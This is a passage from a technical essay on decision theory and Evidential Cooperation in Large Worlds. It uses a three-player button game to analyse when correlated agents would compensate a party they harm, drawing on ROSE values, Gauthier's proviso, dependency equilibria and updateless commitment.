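For a more threat-resistant approach, Treutlein recommends looking at the *ROSE value*, proposed in 2022 by an author who writes as Diffractor. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes an earlier method that splits the players into two coalitions, each of which tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. These contests determine everyone's share, so players benefit from being good at causing harm.

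Suppose Bob has three options and Alice can only pay him (the numbers are invented):

| Bob's option | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | $40 | $0 |
| **Cooperative** | $30 | $30 |
| **Harmful** | $20 | −$100 |

Under the older method, Bob's fallback is the harmful option, because it puts him furthest ahead of Alice. The two then split the $140 they gain by moving to the cooperative option. Alice pays Bob $60, which leaves him with $90 and her with −$30. If the harmful option cost her $200, he would end up with $140.

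Under ROSE, Alice pays Bob only enough to make the cooperative option as good for him as the selfish one. He gets $40 and she gets $20, however harmful the third option is.

ROSE stands for Random-Order Surplus Extraction. With more players, we put them in a random order. Earlier players assume that later players will just pursue their own interests, and pay them as little as possible to do something more useful. The later players then claim whatever further gains they add. A player's ROSE value is its average payoff over all possible orders.

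To resist threats in this way, ROSE gives up Nash's principle that extra options never hurt the player who has them. It still isn't fully threat-proof. A weapon that harms the other player only if they refuse to concede can still benefit its owner, but the benefit depends on what the owner would gain from the concession, not on how much damage the weapon could do.

Diffractor's definition can be applied to the button game. The buttons work independently, so we can calculate the value of each one separately and add them up:

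| | i | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| **i's button** | $0 | +$1.50 | −$0.50 |
| **j's button** | +$1.50 | $0 | −$0.50 |
| **k's button** | +$0.50 | +$0.50 | $0 |
| **Total** | +$2 | +$2 | −$1 |

Each player gets back the dollar it spends on pressing its own button. Player i's button takes a dollar from k. Player k bears that whole loss in three of the six possible orders and none of it in the other three, so it loses $0.50 on average. To reach the totals, all three players press, and i and j each send k $1.

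This is the best outcome for k that i and j have no reason to reject, since each gets exactly the $2 they could have without k. But that is a coincidence. If k had no button, the ROSE values would be $1.50, $1.50 and −$1, so i and j would each give k $0.50 for nothing and would do better to ignore k.

Correlated agents also seem unlikely to all arrive at ROSE independently. ROSE is neither simple nor well known, and those were the qualities Treutlein cited in favor of the Nash solution.

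### Gauthier's baseline

The philosopher David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from rational bargaining, restricts the baseline in a different way. His *Lockean proviso* excludes anything people gained by making others worse off, unless they had to do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. He judges whether someone is worse off by comparing their situation with what they would have had without any interaction. Pushing a person into a pond therefore makes them worse off, but failing to rescue someone already in the water does not.

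The proviso protects k. Without any interaction, all three players would have $0, so i and j don't need to take k's money to avoid a loss. The disagreement point therefore excludes the $2 each that they could make at k's expense, and is (0, 0, 0). Under the Nash solution, each player would get $1.

The rule does much less for player 3 in Treutlein's game. If players 1 and 2 stop pursuing their own goals, player 3 loses 10 units, but it would never have had those units if they didn't exist. Its baseline is therefore 5, not 15. Players 1 and 2 are withholding help rather than doing harm, so they may pursue their shared goal without breaking the rule.

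Gauthier's rule separates two cases that look alike if we ask only how much the third party loses when the others cooperate. That is a reasonable moral distinction, but i and j may not care about it. Gauthier expects people to refuse to cooperate with anyone who exploits them, which would hurt exploiters who needed their help. In the button game, i and j get $2 each without k and only $1 each on Gauthier's terms, so they lose nothing if k refuses. His proviso applies only to people whose cooperation one wants, and i and j don't want k's on those terms.

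## Whether finer correlations can restore cooperation

Once k accepts that i and j will press their buttons with or without it, it loses $2 if it stays out. Finnveden thinks k might still have a reason to help. k could argue that pressing its own button is evidence that i and j will send it money, "so at least I'll end up at -$1.5 instead of -$2". k would end up at -$1.50 if i and j sent it $0.75 each, because it would lose $2 to their buttons and $1 to its own, and get $1.50 back.

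In this argument, pressing and paying are separate choices. Under the all-or-nothing baseline, i and j either carry out the whole deal or do nothing. Their part of the deal costs k $2 and brings it $1.50, so k has no reason to want them to carry it out, however strong the correlation. If k separates the two choices, it can regard the $2 as lost either way and consider only whether its help makes the $1.50 more likely.

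Finnveden does not work out how strongly k would have to believe this. The conditions below use the payoffs of his game, but the derivations are not his.

### What k needs to believe

Suppose i and j would pay k a total of *t* dollars, half each. Let *q* be how much more likely each of them is to press if k presses, and let *r* be how much more likely each is to pay. Both are perceived influences. (In earlier calculations, *q* was a single probability.)

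Pressing costs k $1 for certain. It also makes each of the two harmful presses more likely by *q*, which costs k another 2*q* dollars in expectation. In return, k's expected payments go up by *t* × *r*. So k should press if

*t* × *r* > 1 + 2*q*.

| What k's help is evidence of | *q* | *r* | Payment k needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pressing and paying** | 1 | 1 | More than $3 |
| **Paying, and to some extent pressing** | 0.5 | 1 | More than $2 |
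| **Paying only** | 0 | 1 | More than $1 |
| **Paying only, and less reliably** | 0 | 0.5 | More than $2 |
| **Neither** | 0 | 0 | No payment is enough |

In the first row, which is the all-or-nothing baseline, k has to recover everything it loses when all three press. That is more than the $2 its button is worth to i and j. In the third row, k only has to recover the dollar it spends on its own button.

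A stronger correlation with i and j's paying helps k, but a stronger correlation with their pressing hurts it. A single number for k's influence on whether the others "cooperate" can't represent both effects.

There is some reason to expect *r* to be larger than *q*. Agents *i* and *j* press to get each other's help, and *k* has no such reason for anything it does. But if *k* presses to be paid, and *i* and *j* pay to get *k*'s help, each side is making its half of the same trade. How closely real agents' choices are linked in this way is a separate question.

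In principle, *q* could even be negative. If k's help were a sign that agents like these are generally considerate, it might suggest that i and j won't press at k's expense. If *q* were below −0.5, k should press even without payment. But being considerate would cost i and j $2 each, and nothing in the game gives them a reason for it.

### What i and j would pay

k's belief also has to be one that i and j could justify by actually paying. Suppose i already expects to trade with j. Paying k costs i *t*/2 for certain, and what i wants in return is the dollar it gets if k presses. If paying makes k's help more likely by *s*, i should pay if *s* is greater than *t*/2. The same holds for j.

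i's influence on j does not enter into this. If i pays, j may well pay too, but that money goes to k. So the close resemblance that makes the trade between i and j work is no help here. The correlation has to run between agents in different positions, one of whom gains from the buttons while the other loses.

If *q* is zero, k needs a payment *t* greater than 1/*r*, while i and j will pay only if *t* is less than 2*s*. A payment acceptable to all three exists if 2*rs* > 1. If *r* and *s* both equal *c*, the condition becomes *c*² > 1/2, so *c* must exceed about 0.71.

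At *c* = 0.8, k needs more than $1.25, and i and j are together willing to pay anything less than $1.60. A total payment of about $1.38 would give each of the three an expected gain of about $0.11. At *c* = 0.7, k needs about $1.43 but i and j are willing to pay only less than $1.40, so no payment is acceptable to all three.

Finnveden's two-party formula gives the same threshold if we treat i and j as one party. Because k spends $1 to provide $2, its leverage is 2. The leverage of i and j is 1 because they send money dollar for dollar. Multiplying both influences by both leverages gives 2*c*², which must be greater than 1.

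The trade between i and j requires a perceived influence of only one third. Between one third and 0.71, i and j have reason to press at k's expense, but k has no reason to join them. Above 0.71, a deal is harder to reach if k's help is to any degree evidence that i and j are pressing, because *q* must stay below *c*² − 1/2. If *c* is 0.8, *q* must be below 0.14.

A threshold of 0.71 is demanding, but it applies only if the game is played once. Suppose many distant groups play it, each with the same three sets of values. As with the paperclip maximisers, what k loses by pressing then comes mostly from other agents with its values, who are more likely to press if it does. Let *c*<sub>same</sub> be an agent's influence on others in its own position, and *c*<sub>cross</sub> the influence between k's position and the other two. k's condition is now *t* × *c*<sub>cross</sub> > *c*<sub>same</sub>,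 and i's is *c*<sub>cross</sub> > (*t*/2) × *c*<sub>same</sub>. A deal exists if *c*<sub>cross</sub>/*c*<sub>same</sub> is above 0.71, even if both influences are small.

For example, influences of 0.08 across positions and 0.10 within them allow the same payments as before, between $1.25 and $1.60. But with correlations this weak, even a small *q* would prevent a deal. It would be enough for k's help to make the others 1.4 percentage points more likely to press.

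### Dependency equilibria

So far, each player's beliefs have been stipulated separately. It isn't obvious that k's belief about i and j can be combined with their beliefs about k in one consistent set of probabilities. Wolfgang Spohn proposed a way to check this in 2003, and Treutlein adapts a version that Spohn published in 2007.

A *dependency equilibrium* is a joint belief about everyone's actions in which each action played is best by conditional expected utility. Let *p* be a probability distribution over all combinations of actions. If player *i* takes action *a*, its conditional expected utility is

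EU<sub>i</sub>(*a*) = Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) × *u*<sub>i</sub>(*a*, *b*),

where the sum runs over every combination *b* of the other players' actions. If *p* gives every action of every player some probability, it is a dependency equilibrium when no action has a higher conditional expected utility than any other action open to the same player.

*Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the probability is 3/8 that both cooperate, 3/8 that both defect, and 1/8 for each of the two mixed outcomes. A player who cooperates then has a 3/4 chance of meeting cooperation, and one who defects has a 1/4 chance. Both actions have an expected payoff of 1.5, so this is a dependency equilibrium. The perceived influence is 0.5,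 the value at which the two actions should tie when cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and the other player's cooperation raises it by 2.

The definition needs an extra step when some actions have no probability at all. We can't calculate what k should expect if it refuses by conditioning on an event with probability zero, because that would mean dividing by zero. Spohn's solution is to approach the equilibrium through a series of distributions in which everything is possible. In full, *p* is a dependency equilibrium if there is a sequence of distributions *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, *p*<sub>3</sub>, … that meets these conditions:

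- The sequence converges to *p*.
- Each distribution in the sequence gives every action of every player a positive probability.
- For each player, any action with positive probability under *p* has a conditional expected utility that is, in the limit, at least as high as that of any alternative.

This differs from a Nash equilibrium because the players' choices can be evidence about one another. Treutlein proves that if every distribution in the sequence makes the choices independent, only Nash equilibria are left. In the button game, that means nobody presses.

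Dependency equilibrium also differs from Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator might draw a combination of actions at random and tell each player its own part. In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by disobeying while the others' choices stay the same. k would always save a dollar by disobeying an instruction to press, so it never presses in a correlated equilibrium. In a dependency equilibrium, k also has to consider what it could infer about the others from its own disobedience.

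### The folk theorem

Treutlein proves that any definite choice of actions that gives every player at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn had shown this for two players. Game theorists call this kind of result a *folk theorem*, meaning that it shows a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria.

The proof puts almost all the probability on the desired outcome and nearly all the rest on the Nash equilibrium. An agent who considers deviating from the desired outcome therefore expects the others to play the Nash equilibrium, so the proof uses the all-or-nothing baseline.

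In the button game, the Nash equilibrium gives everyone $0. The theorem therefore covers the deal in which all three press and get $1 each. It doesn't cover Finnveden's suggestion, because it leaves k with −$1.50.

Spohn and colleagues show more generally that any definite choice of actions that is at least as good for everyone as some *dependency* equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. "i and j press, k does nothing" is a dependency equilibrium, since k could believe that if it pressed it would still get no payment, and i and j could each believe that if it didn't press, the other wouldn't either. The payoffs are $2, $2 and −$2. In Finnveden's outcome they are $2.25, $2.25 and −$1.50, which is better for all three, so that outcome is also a dependency equilibrium.

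A player's expected payoff in a dependency equilibrium also has a lower limit, its *security level*, which is the most the player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. This is $0 for i and j, and −$2 for k. So k can never be led to press for nothing while i and j both press, since that would leave it with −$3.

### Building the equilibrium

We can construct beliefs that support Finnveden's outcome directly. Suppose i and j can each do nothing, press, or press and pay $0.75, while k can do nothing or press. Let *e* be a small probability, and give weight to three combinations:

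| i and j | k | Probability | Payoffs to i, j and k |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Press and pay $0.75 each** | Presses | 1 − *e* − *e*² | $2.25, $2.25, −$1.50 |
| **Press without paying** | Does nothing | *e* | $2, $2, −$2 |
| **Do nothing** | Does nothing | *e*² | $0, $0, $0 |

If i presses and pays, it must be in the first row, so it expects $2.25. If it presses without paying, it is in the second row and expects $2. If it does nothing, it expects $0. Pressing and paying is best, and the same is true for j.

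If k presses, it expects −$1.50. If it does nothing, it could be in either of the last two rows, so it expects

−2 × *e* / (*e* + *e*²) = −2 / (1 + *e*).

k's expected payoff from refusing approaches −$2 as *e* approaches zero, and it is already about −$1.98 when *e* is 1 percent. So pressing is best for k as well, and the first row is a dependency equilibrium.

Swapping the two small probabilities gives "nobody does anything" probability *e* and "only i and j press" probability *e*². Nothing changes for i and j, but k's refusal is now worth −2*e* / (1 + *e*), which approaches $0 as *e* approaches 0. k would therefore rather refuse, so these beliefs no longer support the deal.

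Both versions put almost all the probability on the same outcome, and as *e* shrinks the two distributions become indistinguishable. They differ only in which of two very unlikely events is much less likely than the other. That ranking determines k's baseline, which is the exclusion baseline in the first version and the all-or-nothing baseline in the second.

k may also hold an intermediate belief, that if it refuses, i and j will press with probability *w* and otherwise do nothing. Refusing is then worth −$2*w*, so k should accept −$1.50 if *w* is above 0.75. This agrees with the condition *t* × *r* > 1 + 2*q*, where *t* is 1.5, *r* is 1 and *q* is 1 − *w*.

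Spohn and colleagues give a second definition that makes the ranking explicit. It replaces the sequence with a *lexicographic probability*, an ordered list of distributions in which each one matters only for events that all the earlier ones give probability zero. The list "trade with k, then the pair alone, then nobody" passes their test, but fails if the last two are swapped. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly defines a dependency equilibrium as a distribution together with a "conditional completion", which supplies the missing beliefs about what the others do if a player does something unexpected. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency equilibria*, offer alternative definitions to deal with the division by zero.

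These definitions make the baseline clearer, but none of them determines what it should be. Calling an outcome a dependency equilibrium means only that *some* consistent beliefs would support it.

### Beliefs that are consistent but implausible

The deal that gives everyone $1 is also a dependency equilibrium, and it is much better for k. But it requires i to believe that if i pressed and kept its money, the chance of j pressing would be no more than two thirds, even if i expected no help from k. If i expected j to do the same as i did, i would expect to get $2 instead of $1. Since i and j are in identical positions, i has every reason to expect that j would do the same.

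Dependency equilibria don't exclude such beliefs, because the definition only requires each player's choice to be best given the conditional probabilities we assign. In one of Spohn and colleagues' other examples, two players get 2 each if they both choose the first option, 1 each if they both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. One dependency equilibrium of this game has each player certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever it does. Both are then sure to get nothing, and neither expects to do better by switching.

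They also discuss the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. An even split is a dependency equilibrium if the proposer thinks that a greedier offer would probably be rejected. But with more possible offers, every division would be a dependency equilibrium under suitable beliefs. Spohn and colleagues leave open how to choose among equilibria, and say that the problem looks even more pressing than for Nash equilibria.

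They do offer models of how players could arrive at such beliefs. A player starts with some probabilities and repeatedly shifts weight towards the actions with the highest conditional expected utility. If this process converges, it reaches a dependency equilibrium, but it may never converge. Some versions gradually eliminate the correlation the player started with, while another, in which players record which combinations of actions have occurred, preserves it.

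A record of that kind would help k only if it included refusals, because if everyone has always carried out the deal, the record doesn't show what i and j do when k stays out. In ECL there is no record, because the agents have never interacted. Treutlein accepts that it is too restrictive to assume a shared belief without something that could produce it, such as repeated interaction or agents simulating one another, but he uses the assumption as a starting point.

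We can restrict the beliefs by specifying whose choices depend on whose. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies a concept that does this with a graph of the players, allowing cases between complete independence and unrestricted dependence. If only i and j are connected, k's choice is no evidence about either of them, so k has no reason to spend its dollar. Connecting k to the others makes a deal possible. But the graph connects players rather than particular choices, so it doesn't by itself establish that k's help is evidence of payment and not of pressing.

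Having three parties also affects how we must describe their beliefs. Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami use a similar concept, in which each player has separate expectations about every other player. Spohn and colleagues say this is equivalent with two players but not with three, because it treats the others as independent of each other. Such expectations would be enough for k, which only adds up what i and j each do to it. But they would leave out the connection between i and j, which is why k expects those two to press without k.

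### Translucent players

In most game theory, if one player switches strategies, the others' strategies stay the same. Halpern and Pass (2013) take a different approach in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, allowing a player to believe that the others would switch too. Such players are "translucent" to one another, perhaps because a face or gesture gives away a change of mind.

Halpern and Pass put one restriction on these beliefs. Each player must be rational, must believe that the others would still be rational if she switched, and so on. This avoids the problem Andrea had with common rationality, because k can consider refusing and still assume that i and j would respond sensibly.

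The strategies that survive this restriction are those left after we repeatedly remove the *minimax dominated* ones. A strategy is minimax dominated if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of some other strategy.

In the button game, this doesn't rule out k pressing the button. Even without any payment, k would get −$1 if it pressed and the others did nothing, but it could get −$2 if it didn't press. So pressing survives, although it is never k's best response when the others' choices are fixed. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), which extends superrational reasoning to games where the players are in different positions, gives another example of a strategy that survives this way without ever being a best response.

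Spohn and colleagues describe the resulting equilibria as, roughly, the surviving outcomes that give every player at least its security level. In the button game, these include nobody pressing, the deal between i and j alone, Finnveden's outcome and the equal split. So k can hold either baseline under translucency too, because i and j could rationally stop pressing or carry on.

A translucent player can support the beliefs by saying that the others would see her change her mind, whereas in ECL nobody would see it.

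### Finding out who is cooperating

Perhaps agents should settle the baseline by observing one another. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, proposed a two-step procedure, which *Co-operative Utilitarianism* quotes. Each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences. It then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group behaves.

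The standard example has two agents, Whiff and Poof, who do best if they both push a button. Whiff should push if Poof is going to cooperate, but if Poof has decided for unrelated reasons not to push, Whiff should recognise that Poof isn't available and not push either. Neither the all-or-nothing baseline nor the exclusion baseline is built into the procedure, since whether cooperation continues without someone depends on who else is willing.

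Regan was writing about utilitarians, who all want the same thing. If i, j and k cared only about the total money, all three would press and nobody would ask for compensation. If k wasn't available, i and j would still press, since this adds $2 to the total even after we subtract k's losses.

When each player cares only about its own money, the group no longer has a single "best plan". Player k will help for more than $1 but not for less, so i and j must decide what to pay k before they can decide whether it belongs to the group. They could also treat k as an outsider, take each other as the whole group, and follow the second step by pressing.

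The first step can also destroy the evidence that correlated agents rely on, as the postal worker's prediction did. If k learned that i and j were certain to press and pay, it would do $1 better by refusing. Regan's agents would still help because they want the best overall result.

### Committing before anyone knows their role

The players' remaining option is to decide as if they didn't yet know who would be k. Lukas Gloor calls this *updateless compromise* in the CLR post. In his example, two brothers share a pizza, and one turns out to be hungrier. Before knowing which of them it would be, both might have preferred a rule that gives the hungrier one more. An updateless agent keeps to the rule it would have agreed to, even if it now knows that it loses by doing so.

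If the players in the button game are all equally likely to be k, they should all prefer full cooperation, which pays each of them $1 on average, to excluding k, which pays about $0.67. This is true even if nobody compensates k, because payments between players don't change the average.

So this route gets k to press, but it doesn't necessarily protect k. Without compensation, the player who turns out to be k has to press its button and lose $3, when it would lose only $2 by refusing. The agents could include compensation in the rule without lowering the average payoff. But if the three roles are equally likely, an agent who cares only about its own expected payoff has no reason to insist on compensation.

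If the roles aren't equally likely, the agents disagree. To an agent whose probability of being k is *p*, full cooperation without compensation is worth 3 − 6*p* dollars, while excluding k is worth 2 − 4*p*, as before. For two different agents, that gives:

| Chance of being k | All press, no compensation | Only i and j press | All press, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 percent** | $2.40 | $1.60 | $1 |
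| **60 percent** | −$0.60 | −$0.40 | $1 |

The first agent would willingly commit to a rule that never compensates k, while the second would prefer no cooperation to that rule. The second would accept an equal split, but the first has no selfish reason to offer one.

Gloor raises this objection to using updatelessness in ECL. Even someone who has barely thought about the matter probably has some idea of whether their values would gain. If I commit because I expect my values to gain, my commitment is no evidence that agents who expect theirs to lose will also commit. He thinks even small differences in these expectations can break the correlation.

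It's also unclear how far back an agent should go to find a point where it didn't know its position. It could be when the agent first understood the case for updatelessness, or a hypothetical state of ignorance before it knew anything about its own values. The further back we go, the closer the chances are to equal, but the less the imagined commitment resembles one that anybody made. Gloor warns that his discussion is probably confused in places, and he doubts that people could keep such a commitment after learning they had lost by it. He still thinks it may be reasonable to resolve now to honour a past commitment if further thought shows that making it would have been rational.

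## Whose choices are evidence about whose

Consistent beliefs can support either baseline, so k needs another reason to prefer one, such as how closely its decision resembles i's and j's. People who write about ECL disagree about how far this resemblance extends, especially whether it extends to agents with different values.

### Agents who share one's values

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. If so, he thinks, ECL gives humans little reason to change what they do. He later commented that the argument "basically holds up", though he no longer considered the subject very important.

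An agent's values and decisions could be correlated in at least two ways. The same upbringing might shape both what an agent wants and how it reasons. Or its values might directly affect which arguments it finds persuasive, including arguments for cooperating.

This matters because, as in the paperclip example, if you cooperate you also lose help from agents who share your values. *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, an introduction to ECL by Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil, illustrates this with a million agents, 10,000 of which share your values. Each can take $1 for its own values or have $3 divided equally among all million agents. Your choice shifts the probability that another agent makes the same choice by 0.2 percentage points if it shares your values and by 0.1 if it doesn't.

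Taking the dollar yields about $21 in expectation for your values, nearly all of it from agents with the same values who take theirs too. Sharing yields about $30, nearly all of it from agents with other values. So sharing is better. But if your influence on agents with other values were only a tenth of your influence on agents with your values, sharing would be worth about $7, and taking the dollar would still be worth $21. With these numbers, sharing is better only if your influence on agents with other values is at least about a third of your influence on agents with your values.

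Having 99 times as many agents with other values doesn't help much, because each of them passes on only one percent of its $3 to your values. Nguyen and colleagues call the ratio of the two influences highly contested and take no joint position on it, but Nguyen thinks it is high enough for ECL to matter.

The same ratio decides what happens to k. Suppose again that many distant groups play the button game, and that the influence between any two positions is the same fraction of the influence within a position. Agents i and j each give up $1 to get $3, so they need a ratio above one third. A deal that includes k needs about 0.71. This gives three cases:

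| Influence across positions, as a fraction of influence within them | What the players have reason to do | k's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.33** | Nobody presses | $0 |
| **Between 0.33 and 0.71** | i and j press | −$2 |
| **Above 0.71** | A deal with k is possible, if k's help is not also evidence of pressing | Better than −$2 |

If DiGiovanni's scepticism were right and the correlations were weak enough, k would be better off, because i and j would have no reason to cooperate either. Moderate correlations are worst for k. The correlations could also be uneven. If i's and j's values resemble each other more than they resemble k's, the ratio might be 0.5 between i and j but only 0.2 between either of them and k. Then i and j would cooperate to k's detriment, and k would have no way to join them.

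### Shared origins

Jim Buhler gives a reason to expect this kind of unevenness, in an essay he wrote in 2023. He published it later with a warning that it doesn't necessarily reflect his current views and that DiGiovanni makes the same case better. Buhler accepts that ECL is rational in theory. His question is whether it should change what a human actually works on, and he thinks this requires three things:

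- Some of the agents whose decisions are correlated with hers have different values.
- She can find out what those values are and how common they are, or at least find some useful rules of thumb for helping them.
- She knows what to do to promote the resulting compromise better than she would by just pursuing her own values.

Buhler mainly attacks the second condition. Oesterheld had suggested that we can make rough guesses about the values of superrational agents in general. Buhler replies that the agents correlated with *you* may be very unrepresentative of superrational agents as a whole.

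He argues that two agents need compatible decision theories for their decisions to be correlated. They must also process information similarly and have received compatible evidence, so that they reach the same beliefs about whether they are correlated. If two agents meet these conditions, the most likely explanation is a common origin, just as two animals that look and behave exactly alike are probably related. Whatever they have in common, such as genes or experiences, has probably shaped their values too.

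Buhler imagines Alice after lunch, playing a prisoner's dilemma against either herself before lunch or a random superrational agent from elsewhere in the multiverse. The earlier Alice is surely more likely to make the same choice as she does. But he thinks even that correlation is fragile, because her mood or who told her about the problem could lead her to reason differently.

The two parts of this argument support different conclusions. If a change of mood is enough to break a correlation, Alice is weakly correlated with other agents whether or not they share her values. In a large world that needn't matter, since only the ratio counts. The argument from shared origins is relevant to the ratio, because it implies that the remaining correlations will mostly be with agents like her. Buhler treats correlation as all or nothing for simplicity, which makes it hard to say how low the ratio would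 be.

He considers a fallback argument that those of Alice's correlated partners who *do* have different values might be representative of superrational agents. He sees no reason to believe this, since only a few narrow paths lead an agent to be correlated with her. She could try to simulate those paths, but tiny differences would matter so much that the simulations would probably use more resources than she could gain from trade. He advises continuing to pursue one's original values until somebody produces better evidence.

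In the button game, everybody knows what everyone wants and who harms whom. If i were as uncertain as Buhler thinks we are, it couldn't work out a three-way deal, but it also couldn't work out that it should cooperate with j and ignore k, because excluding someone also takes information.

### The case for wider correlations

Nguyen and colleagues expect agents with different values to reason in somewhat similar ways. If there is one objectively correct way to reason, careful thinkers should tend to find it. Even if there isn't, successful agents should tend to pick up similar methods, because those methods work. Some agents will endorse cooperating with a near-copy, think about what follows, and arrive at something like ECL. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this is contested.

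Such convergence would make k more similar to i and j, but it wouldn't necessarily make their actions more similar. By reasoning well, i and j conclude that they can get $2 each without k. If k reasons equally well, it will see that they have concluded this.

Nguyen and colleagues also consider agents who face different options. They describe three agents, A, B and C, none of whom can trade directly with another. A can clap her hands, which amounts to giving money away, or do nothing. On their account, she should think of her choice as "give or keep" and expect the others to describe theirs in the same way. She should then give, because this makes it more likely that the agent who can help her will also give, even if that agent is not the one she helps.

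This works well in a circle where A can help B, B can help C, and C can help A, because leaving anyone out breaks the circle. The button game contains a smaller circle, in which i helps j and j helps i. These two can describe their choice as "give or keep" while considering only each other.

The companion FAQ, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, tries to address this kind of difficulty with a single, more abstract decision to commit to benefiting the combined values of the agents one cooperates with. This assumes that the commitment is natural enough for many different agents to think of it, that agents can make it, and that they are all in a reasonably similar situation when deciding whether to do so.

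The third assumption is the doubtful one for k. A commitment to the largest combined total would cost k $3 unless the others compensated it, so k, unlike i and j, has a strong reason to reject it. A commitment that included compensation would be fairer to k, but i and j would then have a reason to prefer something narrower.

The FAQ also has an example that shows how hard it can be to agree on what "not cooperating" means. Suppose another agent can do one of three things:

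- pay $1 so that you get $10;
- keep its dollar, which leaves you with nothing;
- keep its dollar and also give you $1 at no cost to itself.

The first is clearly cooperation, but you might regard the third as normal, while the other agent regards the second as normal. The two of you would then measure your gains from different baselines. k and the others could disagree in a similar way. Agent i might regard trading with j as its default behaviour, while k might regard that trade as what a deal was supposed to replace.

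The FAQ gives a more practical reply to Buhler's point about not knowing what others value. It recommends actions that a broad range of agents would probably welcome, such as being more pluralistic about morality or making future AI systems cooperative, and leaving the details for later. It also reports Oesterheld's rough estimate that acting on ECL is worth about as much to his values as multiplying his resources, and those of correlated agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. This advice is less useful to an agent in k's position, because the actions that a broad range of agents would welcome may harm it.

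### An argument addressed to the harmed party

Some defenders of ECL have considered an agent who thinks that cooperation among distant agents is, on the whole, bad for its values. The agent may be tempted to refuse to cooperate, since its refusal would be evidence that others refuse too.

One reply is that the situation isn't symmetric. The agent is really following the policy "cooperate if more cooperation in the world would be good for my values, and otherwise don't." Agents who think like it will follow the same policy, but many of them will cooperate because they benefit from cooperation. An agent that refuses because cooperation harms it will therefore still suffer from the others' cooperation, and it will get none of the benefits of taking part.

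This is probably the clearest argument for the exclusion baseline. Asking the same question leads the agents to behave differently. If k reasons this way, it should expect i and j to press whether or not it helps them.

Defenders then argue that the harmed agent should therefore judge cooperation from an impartial standpoint, such as a best guess about the distribution of values across the multiverse, and join in if cooperation is good by that standard. This step is less convincing because it assumes that k can get the benefits of taking part. But i and j can apply the same kind of policy to k that k applied to cooperation in general: "include another party if including it is good for my values, and otherwise don't." In the button game, including k on terms that leave it with $0 or more is bad for at least one of i and j. The reasoning that implies k can't stop the others by refusing is also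 a reason for k to doubt that they will do much for it if it joins.

k might still get a smaller payment, as Finnveden suggested. Its reason would then be the particular trade on offer rather than the merits of cooperation in general.

### Influence that runs one way

So far, if k's choice is evidence about i's, then i's choice has usually been evidence about k's as well. The FAQ says this might fail. Agents might form separate clusters, with correlations within each cluster but none between them, or one agent might know far more than another. A superintelligence that already knew everything we do would get no new evidence about our actions from its own choice.

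Two agents with the same beliefs can influence each other to different degrees. Suppose A and B agree that A has a 90 percent chance of cooperating, that B has a 50 percent chance, and that there is a 48 percent chance that both do. B's chance of cooperating is about 53 percent if A cooperates and 20 percent if A refuses, so A's influence on B is about 33 percentage points. B's influence on A is only 12 points, because A is 96 percent likely to cooperate if B does and 84 percent likely if B doesn't. But if the agents share the same probabilities, one influence can't be zero unless the other is too, so one-way influence requires different beliefs.

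The FAQ considers a case in which Alice has influence on Bob, Bob on Charlie, and Charlie on Alice. It tentatively concludes that Alice should help Charlie, not Bob. The reason is that if Alice follows the rule "help whoever I have influence on", she helps Bob, and her following it makes it more likely that Bob helps Charlie, which does nothing for her. If she instead follows the rule "help whoever has influence on me", she helps Charlie, and her following it makes it more likely that Bob helps her.

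i and j would then have reason to help k only if k's choice is evidence about theirs from k's point of view, and they would also need to see their own payment as evidence that k presses. What k knows matters here as well. If k is already certain that i and j will press, its help is no longer evidence that they do, which is what k wants. But if it is also certain whether they will pay, its help is no evidence of payment either. More information helps k only if it settles the first question and leaves the second one open.

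Prediction can also connect k's help with a payment. The FAQ distinguishes ECL from *acausal trade*, in which agents typically try to simulate each other and follow conditional policies like "I do this for you if you do that for me." If i could predict k, it could follow the rule "pay k only if k is going to press." This would connect the payment, but not i's trade with j, to k's help. k would have to be able to work out that i follows this rule, and i would have to find the prediction worth making for the sake of at most $1.

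### Beliefs that reality never tests

Even if all three players are very capable, there may be no correct value for these influences that they could all discover.

Suppose Alice and Bob are computer programs that can read each other's code. They are about equally complicated, so neither can work out exactly what the other will do. Alice notices that their code is similar in some important respects, and concludes that if she cooperates, Bob probably does too. But each program's output is a mathematical fact, so the option Alice decides against was impossible all along.

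It is hard to say what makes a belief about such an impossible alternative right or wrong. For example, no calculation will settle whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if the second digit of π were 9. We can only rely on the habits of thought we have developed while working on questions that do have answers.

If Alice is wrong about what Bob does, she can find out, but her prediction about what he *would* do if she cooperated is tested only if she does cooperate. Two agents could therefore agree about everything that ever happens and still disagree about what would follow from choices that nobody makes.

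This can prevent a deal. Suppose Alice decides against making a commitment because she thinks Bob would react badly, when in fact he would have reciprocated. Bob notices that she hasn't committed, and they fail to cooperate. Neither has seen a prediction fail, so neither has learned anything, and the same thing can happen again.

For k, the untested belief is the baseline, meaning what i and j would do if k refused. Two versions of k could each have carried out the same deal with i and j a thousand times and predicted every outcome correctly, while one believes that i and j would carry on without it if it refused and the other believes that they would stop. In the dependency equilibrium that supports Finnveden's outcome, these beliefs differ only in which of two tiny probabilities is larger. Experience may never give either version a reason to revise its belief.

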